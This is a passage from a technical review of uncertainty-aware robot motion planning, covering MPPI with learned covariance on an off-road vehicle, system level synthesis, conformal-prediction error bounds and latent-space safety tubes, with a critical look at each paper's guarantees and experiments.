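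Feedback also reduces the standard deviation of the heading after five seconds from 1.8 to 0.4 degrees. Heading matters because the planner looks up the ground under each wheel, and on a vehicle three metres long, a small heading error can put a wheel in a ditch.

### Scoring a plan by its worst point

The planner uses *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which tries many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving much more weight to those with low cost. The planner tries about 18,000 action sequences at a time and predicts a path and the covariance around it for each.

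At each step of each path, the planner tests nine points: the mean, and a pair of points on opposite sides of it for each of the four variables in P. The covariance sets the directions and distances of these points from the mean, and a factor c, normally 2, scales the distances. The planner calculates the cost at each point, including the risk of hitting an obstacle, rolling over or entering unknown ground, then adds up the highest cost from each step along the path. Since the worst point may be on the left at one step and on the right at the next, the total can correspond to a course that no vehicle could drive.

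The planner does not penalize uncertainty itself, so a wide spread adds little to a path's cost in an open field, while the same spread between two trees adds a lot. *Trajectory Distribution Control for Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Steering* (2021) had already included the spread of closed-loop trajectories in an MPPI planner but, as Gibson and colleagues note, calculated the cost only at the mean.

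The gains change only the covariance, and each of the 18,000 candidates is still a fixed list of actions. On an unstable system, nearly all such candidates diverge. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control*, prove that the number of samples needed to find one good sequence for an unstable linear system grows exponentially with the horizon. By their formula, going from 10 steps to 20 with a growth factor of 1.2 takes about 27 times as many samples. They put a feedback law inside some of the sampled rollouts and used the method to control a real humanoid robot. They count autonomous driving among the tasks that are stable enough for ordinary MPPI, which may be why fixed lists of actions were enough for Gibson and colleagues.

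### Ablations and field runs

The ablations compare versions of the model by computing the training loss on recorded driving. Most changes made little difference, and the size of the networks mattered less than their structure. Estimating forces instead of accelerations helped. Removing A from the covariance update while keeping the physical conversion of the noise performed very poorly. Using one network for both the mean and the noise was also clearly worse, even when it was twice the size. The best single change was letting the steering, brake and engine models keep training with the rest, which cut the larger steering errors by about a quarter.

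All these comparisons evaluate the forecast for recorded actions, before the gains are applied, so they support the learned uncertainty but not the feedback correction. The result for A is somewhat relevant to the correction, because the gains work by changing A. If a network predicted the spread at each step directly, there would be no A for the gains to change.

In the longest field run the paper describes, the vehicle covered about 3.3 kilometres of fields, woods and trail in 8.7 minutes, averaging 6.2 metres per second. It sped up in the open and slowed among trees. In another run it slid sideways in mud at up to 5 metres per second without hitting anything, although the model had no information about the mud. It also drove slowly through a narrow passage between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep, where an earlier version of the software had rolled the vehicle into the ditch.

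The planner slows down for learned uncertainty, but also for unknown ground, high predicted forces on the suspension and, through explicit limits, steep slopes, so Gibson and colleagues go too far in attributing the changes of speed on the long run entirely to the learned uncertainty. The earlier software had no uncertainty forecast and relied on hand-written speed rules, so the passage by the ditch is evidence for the new planner as a whole rather than for the uncertainty forecast alone.

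The only controlled comparison was on trails, where they drove the same route with c = 2 and with c = 1.

| | c = 2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First trail, 1.92 km: time | 204 s | 179 s |
| First trail: median speed | 9.5 m/s | 11.2 m/s |
| First trail: time at the speed limiter | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Second trail, about 1 km: time | 99 s | 93 s |
| Second trail: median speed | 11.0 m/s | 11.8 m/s |
| Second trail: time at the speed limiter | 1.0% | 6.6% |

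Halving the distance of the test points from the mean raised the average speed by 13% on the first trail and 7% on the second. There was only one run per setting, but the increase is what one would expect. Since the gains also narrow the forecast, it suggests that the vehicle would have driven more slowly without them. No field run used K = 0, however, and the paper illustrates the effect of the gains only with a plot of one example trajectory. The speed increase also does not show that the narrower forecast is correct, and the paper does not report how often the vehicle stayed within the corrected spread.

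### Whether the vehicle tracks as the gains assume

Gibson and colleagues call the correction a "heuristic" that moves the forecast towards the closed-loop spread. They do not present it as an estimate of that spread. The narrower forecast is right only if the real vehicle returns to its planned path as quickly as K implies.

Suppose the real corrections in the steering example follow κ = −0.0025y − 0.1ψ, so that deviations die out half as fast as the planner assumes. The standard deviation after five seconds is then 0.19 metres instead of 0.07. The vehicle would stay within the 0.14-metre margin only 55% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

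The vehicle has no separate controller that applies K. It corrects itself only by replanning, so the strength of its corrections depends on the planner. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) shows that when MPPI starts each search from its previous plan, the amount of random variation in the sampled actions acts as the feedback gain of the running system. Changing that amount would change how closely the vehicle tracks its plan, but K in the forecast would stay the same. The simplified B also leaves out delays, although the 2023 paper describes the delay of the steering and brake actuators as significant. In a slide, the tyres may have little grip left for any correction.

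There is some reason to expect replanning to be most accurate where accuracy matters. Between two trees, the planner heavily penalizes any departure from the path, so each new plan should bring the vehicle back. In an open field, a new plan may abandon the old path, but the deviation does no harm there.

Even with exactly the right K, the corrected forecast can be too wide or too narrow, because the network learned the noise Q without feedback. Suppose that without feedback, deviations neither grow nor fade, and the only error is a constant push whose size varies from run to run with standard deviation σ. If the network represents this push as independent noise of a fixed size at each step, the loss over 250 steps is lowest when that noise has a standard deviation of about 11σ. If the feedback gains then reduce the growth factor to 0.95, the forecast spread after 250 steps is 36σ, but the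 true spread is only 20σ. With a factor of 0.99, the forecast spread is 79σ and the true spread is 92σ.

One way to avoid guessing K is to calculate it from the planner. *Feedback-MPPI* (2025) works out how the planned action would change if the measured state were slightly different, which gives a local gain. This calculation requires smooth dynamics and costs, but the off-road planner's costs can jump at the edge of an obstacle.

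The other way is to learn the closed-loop spread from data. According to Gibson and colleagues, this would take recordings of the vehicle tracking fixed paths in varied conditions, which nobody collected. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, had trained a network on simulated data of this kind. It predicts a width that the tracking error should stay below with a chosen probability. For 95%, the loss penalises a width that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. When they also had to learn the tracking controller and it tracked poorly, the predicted width grew over time.

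Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Tube MPC*, did this for a real one-legged hopping robot. They simulated 409,600 runs of 20 seconds each, about 95 days in total, in which a fixed controller tracked random plans. They then trained a network on these runs to predict a tube that should hold 90% of the time. In a test with a narrow gap, a planner with a constant tube got through only when they limited its speed to 0.04 metres per second, and took about 40 seconds. With the learned tube, the planner moved fast in the open, slowed down in the gap and finished in about 20 seconds.

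Tracking data also create a mismatch, because the planner's choices differ from the random plans in the training data. Compton and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, although they shaped the random plans to resemble the planner's. They also varied the simulated robot's physical properties, including its centre of mass by up to 5 millimetres, so that the tube would be wide enough for the real robot. An off-road vehicle would need a simulator that reproduces sand, mud and wet grass equally well, or many kilometres of driving along prescribed paths.

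## Choosing the feedback gains together with the plan

Most of the planners described so far fixed their gains before choosing a plan. SafeMPC, for example, used the same K for every plan. This is simple but can waste control action, since a vehicle needs tight corrections in a narrow gap but can correct more gently in the open. A planner that chooses the gains together with the nominal trajectory can use more control action where the limits are tight. Engineers long avoided this because optimising over the gains directly is hard.

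### Gains that multiply

Take the unstable system from the worked example, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, and allow a different gain at every step. Suppose an error w of up to 0.1 enters at the first step and no others follow. The controller then makes two corrections, with gains K₁ and K₂, which leave a deviation of

(1.2 + K₁)(1.2 + K₂)w

Suppose this deviation may be at most 0.02. Correcting the error at once, with K₁ = −1.2 and K₂ = 0, removes it completely, and so does correcting it one step later, with K₁ = 0 and K₂ = −1.2. But halfway between these choices, with both gains at −0.6, the deviation can reach 0.036, which exceeds the limit.

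Because the gains multiply each other, the set of acceptable gains is not *convex*, meaning that a point on the straight line between two acceptable choices may be unacceptable. Over 20 steps, for example, the effect of the first error is a product of 19 factors, each of which depends on a gain. Without convexity, an optimiser may get stuck at a poor solution. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, give this non-convexity as the reason many methods fix the feedback first and then compute a tube around the plan.

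### Correcting errors instead of deviations

The problem becomes convex if the controller responds to past errors instead of to the current deviation. It can calculate each error one step later, as w = x(next) − 1.2x − u. Let the two corrections be M₁w and M₂w. The remaining deviation is then

(1.44 + 1.2M₁ + M₂)w

The unknowns are now only added, not multiplied together. If the controller corrects the deviation at once, M₁ = −1.2 and M₂ = 0. If it waits, M₁ = 0 and M₂ = −1.44, because the deviation has grown to 1.2w by then. The deviation is also zero halfway between these two choices, where M₁ = −0.6 and M₂ = −0.72.

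The halfway policy also needs less control action at any one step. It never uses more than 0.072, while correcting at once uses up to 0.12 and waiting uses up to 0.144. If the planner could spare only 0.08 per step, the halfway policy would be the only one of the three that is possible.

This form is *affine disturbance feedback*. Each action is a planned value plus a separate multiple of every earlier error. Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski showed in 2006 that it covers exactly the same policies as affine state feedback, provided that the state feedback may also use earlier states. The two-step example shows why. If an error occurs at every step, the second correction is M₂₀w₀ + M₂₁w₁. The deviations are e₁ = w₀ and e₂ = (1.2 + M₁₀)w₀ + w₁, so the controller can apply the same action by setting

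u₂ = v₂ + M₂₁e₂ + (M₂₀ − M₂₁(1.2 + M₁₀))e₁

The fixed gain K = −0.7 is the case M₁₀ = M₂₁ = −0.7 and M₂₀ = −0.35, which makes the last term zero. Every fixed gain corresponds to some choice of M, so optimising over M does at least as well as any fixed gain for the same linear model, horizon and limits.

### Optimising the responses

*System level synthesis* (SLS) makes the effects of the errors the unknowns. For every error w at step j, a matrix Φx(k, j) gives its effect on the state at step k, and a matrix Φu(k, j) gives its effect on the action. These responses must follow the model:

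Φx(k+1, j) = AΦx(k, j) + BΦu(k, j)

In the halfway policy above, the error's effect on the state is 1, then 0.6, then 0, and its effect on the action is −0.6, then −0.72. The equation is linear in the responses, so the problem stays convex. To tighten a limit on the state, the planner adds up how far each earlier error could push the state towards that limit.

*A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger, 2021) proves that SLS and affine disturbance feedback produce the same trajectories. In practice, SLS has the advantage that the planner can constrain the state responses directly and use faster solvers. The planner can also recover ordinary gains from the responses as K = ΦuΦx⁻¹, where Φu and Φx collect the input and state responses over the whole horizon.

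The drawback is the number of unknowns, which grows with the square of the horizon. For a robot with 61 state variables and 12 actions, a fixed gain has 732 entries, while the action responses alone for a 25-step plan have about 220,000. Sieber and colleagues reduce the number by requiring the response to an error to depend only on how long ago the error occurred. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the horizon, but the planner can no longer correct errors more tightly at one point of the plan than at another.

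### Nonlinear models and a faster solver

For a nonlinear learned model, the planner linearises along the nominal trajectory, which gives a different A and B at each step. It should then bound the linearisation remainder and add this bound to the error. Since A and B now depend on the plan, choosing the plan and the feedback together is no longer a convex problem. Solvers therefore optimise the plan with the current safety margins, then optimise the feedback for that plan, recalculate the margins and repeat.

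When the optimiser solves for the plan, it obtains a multiplier for every limit, which measures how much the cost would fall if that limit were slightly looser. The feedback step gives more weight to limits with large multipliers. It can treat the errors at different steps separately, so it solves one LQR problem per step.

Fang and Chou moved both steps to a graphics processor in April 2026. Their solver, GPU-SLS, combines neighbouring time steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. A horizon of 1,000 steps therefore takes about ten rounds instead of 1,000. They compared GPU-SLS with an earlier solver, FastSLS, on a simulated car.

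| Horizon | FastSLS | GPU-SLS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 ms | 9 ms |
| 100 steps | 630 ms | 27 ms |
| 1,000 steps | 189 s | 0.80 s |

In theory, the time grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In the table, it grows about 29-fold between 100 and 1,000 steps, probably because the number of responses grows a hundredfold and the processor can handle only a limited number at once.

The largest problems solved had about 200,000 variables and 80,000 constraints. On a real four-legged Unitree Go2, with 61 state variables, the trajectory planner alone ran 50 times per second and looked 0.5 seconds ahead. In another test, the full method computed tubes as the robot walked, and the robot stayed inside them while passing an obstacle. A simulated humanoid with 75 state variables also stayed inside its tubes.

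On a simulated planar quadrotor, ordinary MPC hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs and GPU-SLS in none. However, ordinary MPC had no safety margins, so this comparison shows the value of the tubes, not of choosing the gains online. Computing the feedback took only about 3% of the time. GPU-SLS leaves out the linearisation error and takes the size of the disturbance as given.

### Error bounds from held-out data

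With a learned model, the engineer first has to find an error bound. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) obtains one with *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its next error.

Suppose an engineer measures a model's error on 149 transitions held out from training. If the next transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 150, so it exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/150. The largest held-out error is therefore a bound that holds with probability at least 149/150, for any network and any distribution of errors. The 150 errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

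The plan covers 15 steps, and the planner allows a 10% chance that the bound fails anywhere along it. At each step, the bound may then fail with a probability of 0.1/15, or 1 in 150. With 10,000 held-out errors, the bound is about the 66th largest error.

Exchangeability fails outside the training data, so the method uses a weighted version, in which a held-out error counts for less the further its state and action are from the planned ones. Its weight is ρ^distance, with ρ slightly below 1. The guaranteed probability falls by a *coverage gap*, which is larger when the distant errors follow a different distribution. The method treats the next error, which is still unknown, as infinite and gives it a weight of 1. If all the data are far enough away, the bound becomes infinite and no safe plan exists.

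A second network predicts a covariance matrix for the error at the planned state and action, which makes the bound an ellipsoid. As the paper defines the scores, this network affects only the ellipsoid's proportions, while the weighted held-out errors determine its size. The planner measures every held-out error relative to the predicted covariance. If the network doubled all its standard deviations, the scores would halve and the final ellipsoid would stay the same.

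For the car in the experiments, ρ is 0.97, and the distance combines metres, radians, speeds and control inputs without rescaling. A data point 20 units away still has a weight of 0.54. With 10,000 equally distant points, the bound would become infinite only if they were about 138 units away, and the car drives in an area of 5 by 10 metres. The weights alone therefore widen the tube only slightly when the car leaves the region covered by its training data.

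The bound can also adapt because the planner adds each new error to the held-out set. If all points had equal weight, large new errors would start to determine the bound once they made up more than 1 in 150 of the data. That takes 15 new errors with 2,250 held-out points and 28 with 4,250. In the experiments, the bound was least reliable just after the car entered unfamiliar territory, when errors fell outside the ellipsoids. The errors returned inside as the car collected data, and as expected, they returned sooner when there were fewer held-out points.

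### A car and a quadcopter outside their training data

The main comparison used a simulated car with four state variables. The car had to cross a strip where the model had no training data, while a change in the dynamics steered it towards an obstacle and altered its acceleration. A simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables had to fly round a sphere with an unfamiliar layer 0.2 metres thick, where an extra force pulled it downwards. One baseline was ordinary MPC without margins, and the other used SLS and conformal prediction with the same spherical bound everywhere.

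| Failed runs | Ordinary MPC | Spherical bound | Ellipsoidal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar region | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Car, unfamiliar strip | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Quadcopter | 6 of 10 | no result | 2 of 10 |

One of the two quadcopter failures with the ellipsoidal bound was a numerical problem without a collision. For the car, the difference could easily be chance. If ordinary MPC and the ellipsoidal method were equally reliable, both failures would occur with ordinary MPC about one time in four. The difference on the quadcopter is larger but also comes from ten runs per method. The results don't show whether choosing the gains online helps, because both conformal versions optimised their gains and no version used a fixed K or fixed actions.

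In a further test, Srinivasan and colleagues removed the training data from a circle in the car's path and added a cost for planning far from the data. The car took a longer route, mostly around the circle, and the average prediction error fell by a factor of about eight.

The guarantee weakens each time the controller replans. The chance of failure at the first step of each new plan may be up to 1 in 150, and the proof adds these chances together. Even without any coverage gap, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to one third after 100 steps and to zero after 150. The planner penalizes ending far from the goal but has no terminal safe set, so there is also no guarantee that a plan will always exist.

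The proof also assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually, in *total variation distance*, between nearby states and actions. This distance is 1, its maximum, for two distributions with no outcomes in common. The true system in the paper is deterministic, so for a given model the error at any one state and action is a fixed number, and two fixed numbers that differ even slightly are at distance 1. The assumption can therefore hold only if something else makes the errors random, such as the choice of training data.

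On a laptop, planning took about 130 milliseconds per step for the car and 222 for the quadcopter. The quadcopter's time step is 50 milliseconds, so the planner was more than four times too slow to run in real time.

### Tubes in a latent space

The planners described so far used physical state variables. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a *world model* that learns its own state from camera images. An encoder network compresses each image into 5 to 48 numbers, depending on the task. These numbers and their recent changes make up the *latent state*, and a second network predicts how an action changes this state.

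Without tubes or constraints, the planner reached its goal in 52% to 94% of runs on four simulated tasks, compared with 3% to 69% for the best of three earlier world models. Training the model only on one-step predictions, without rollouts, reduced the success rate on a task with a two-joint arm from 83.5% to 24.5%.

The safe version, called SLS², uses a classifier to identify dangerous latent states. Nath and colleagues trained it on the latent states of images they had labelled safe or unsafe, then used conformal prediction to choose a score threshold that catches most unsafe images. The planner keeps the whole tube on the safe side of the threshold and inside an ellipsoid of familiar latent states.

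They tested it on three simulated tasks with about 35 runs each. An arm had to avoid a range of folded positions, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two robot arms had to move a rope over a bump. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, then the percentage that both stayed safe and reached the goal.

| | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 100 / 89 |
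| Same constraints, no tubes | 100 / 97 | 31 / 28 | 69 / 61 |
| Learned safety filter | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 |
| Penalty for leaving safe data | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 57 |
| No constraints | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that version differs from SLS² only in leaving out the tubes and their margins. The margins clearly mattered for the cube and the rope. The experiment does not show how much narrower feedback made the margins, since no version computed a tube with fixed actions. Without tubes, the requirement to stay among familiar latent states had little effect. When it was removed too, 25% of the cube runs and 78% of the rope runs were safe.

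SLS² took 0.36 seconds per step for the arm and the cube, and 0.65 seconds for the rope. The training data for the cube and the rope had 20 steps per second, so planning was about 7 times too slow for the cube to run at that rate and 13 times too slow for the rope. The tubes added less than 10% to the computing time.

### From the latent state to the robot

Under the theorem behind SLS², the latent state, which is the encoder's output, stays inside the tube with a chosen probability. This guarantee extends to the robot only if the latent state contains the relevant physical information and the classifier classifies it correctly.

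The encoder can lose information. If the rope touches the bump behind one of the robot arms, the image may look the same as if it didn't. Both situations then have the same latent state, and no constraint on that state can separate them. The training objective favors latent states that are easy to predict, which doesn't ensure that they keep all the information relevant to safety.

The classifier's guarantee is also limited to unsafe images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of them, and all the missed images show the rope touching one corner of the bump. A planner searching for a short route may cut that corner in every run, making every run unsafe even though the classifier meets its 90% guarantee.

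The labels also limit the guarantee. They come from the simulator's known geometry and, for the rope, from an estimate of how far it sags. In a new setting, someone would have to supply enough correctly labelled images of unsafe situations.

Even within the latent space, the proof has conditions that the experiments only partly met. The error sets in the plan must contain the error sets at the states the system actually reaches. For the cube and the rope, Nath and colleagues used the same error set everywhere, so this condition holds automatically. For the arm, the set varies with the state, but the planner evaluates it only on the nominal trajectory. The proof also treats the deviations as linear.

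Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out, but also say that it came from the same expert rollouts they used to train the models. If any transitions were used for both training and calibration, the measured errors would be too small. Also, prediction errors along the planner's path are exchangeable with those along the expert's only if the planner behaves like the expert, which is doubtful when it detours around an obstacle.

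For the rope, they allowed a 40% chance of leaving the tube over the horizon, so the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying inside it. All the rope runs were safe, which is good evidence for the controller in this simulator, but the guarantee explains only part of that result. The hardware test used two real robot arms and a real rope, with no tubes or safety constraints, so it does not test the guarantee.

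### Counting on later learning

A controller may learn more about the system as it runs, besides correcting its later actions, and a planner can take both into account. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, October 2026) presents such a planner, A-SLS. It requires a model whose equations are known except for some constant parameters, such as a mass or the damping in a joint.

Suppose, for example, that x(next) = x + u + θ + w, where θ is an unknown constant of magnitude at most 0.1 and w is noise of magnitude at most 0.01. With a feedback gain of −0.5, the half-width of the tube settles at 0.22, mostly because θ has the same sign at every step.

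After one step, the controller can calculate x(next) − x − u, which equals θ + w₀, and this gives θ to within 0.01. The estimate isn't available in advance, but its accuracy is, so the planner can arrange to subtract the estimate from every later action. The half-width is then 0.11 after the first step and settles at 0.04. Learning θ does not save control action, because the controller has to cancel θ either way. The eventual reserve is 0.11 with or without learning, and the first correction needs 0.165 instead of 0.055.

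The noise w₀ affects both the state and the parameter estimate, and these effects partly cancel after the second step. The half-width is then 0.065, but a planner that treated the two effects as unrelated would get 0.075. A-SLS tracks such dependencies by adding the parameter estimate to the state and expressing every deviation in terms of the original noise and the initial parameter error. It also calculates how accurate the estimates are guaranteed to become under each candidate plan.

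On a simulated car whose unknown parameters acted through the same channels as the controls, this reduced the area of the position tube to 18% of what it was without learning. When the parameters acted directly on the position, the area fell to 53%. In a harder test with two obstacles, the tubes had about a quarter of the area of those from one earlier adaptive planner and about a seventeenth of the area of those from another.

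The planner can also choose actions that improve its estimates. In one simulation, a quadrotor flew in an unknown wind, with random disturbances that were smaller at higher altitude. When a penalty for uninformative measurements was added, the quadrotor climbed to where it could measure the wind more accurately, and both its uncertainty about the wind and its position tube became much smaller.

The largest simulation used a quadruped with 61 state variables and eight joints whose damping was unknown. A-SLS succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while SLS without learning remained stable in 24. Planning took a median of 16 milliseconds, half the time step. Because SLS never updated its parameters, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from forecasting that learning. The simulated robot also had larger errors than the planner assumed, so the formal guarantee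 did not apply to these runs.

In 15 flights of a real Crazyflie drone, the initial thrust estimate was about 10% too high. The drone lost height at first, then recovered after about half a second as the estimate improved, and reached its goal. The planner took about 8 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor, within the 50-millisecond time step.

This approach depends on having the right equations. If the drone's real problem were a loose battery that shifted in flight, no constant thrust parameter would describe it, and the plan could rely on learning that never happens. The assumed limits on the noise must also be right, because the planner uses them to predict how accurate its estimates will become.

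### Plans that change their own error bounds

Conformal prediction requires the held-out errors to be independent of the states where the bound applies. A planner breaks this condition when it computes bounds from those errors and then searches for a plan with small bounds. Suppose it compares 20 routes, and the bound for each has a 1 in 150 chance of being too low. The chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 13%, and the search favours routes with such bounds. This is a form of model exploitation in which the planner exploits errors in the bound.

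In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, the planner computes the error bound at the nominal state, but the real system may be anywhere in the tube. To account for this, the proof lowers the guaranteed probability by an amount proportional to the tube's longest axis. In the worked example, by contrast, a model error that varied with the state widened the tube and could make it grow without limit. A planner that lowers the probability still returns a finite tube, but the probability may be too low for the guarantee to be useful.

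A-SLS includes a bound on the linearisation error, which depends on how far both the state and the action can deviate. A stronger gain can therefore increase the error it is meant to correct, as in SafeMPC. For a given plan and set of gains, the planner can calculate the bound forward in time, because the deviation at each step depends only on earlier errors. But it optimised those gains for the previous bound, so it has to alternate between updating the bound and the gains until they agree. In their real-time form, the other three planners make only one pass per time step, so their margins may be out of date for the current plan.

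Including the linearisation bound made the tube's area almost five times as large for the simulated car with unknown parameters acting on its position. Under the worst disturbances tested, the car was outside the tube at 2.2% of time steps without the bound, and never left it with the bound.

Testing the finished planner avoids some of these problems, because each complete run counts as one sample and the planner can use its calibration data without restriction. But it takes many runs. SLS² completed 35 runs with the rope without a violation. If the runs are independent, this result gives an upper bound of 8% on the failure rate at the 95% confidence level. Lowering the bound below 1% would take about 300 independent runs without a violation, under the same conditions in which the robot will later operate.
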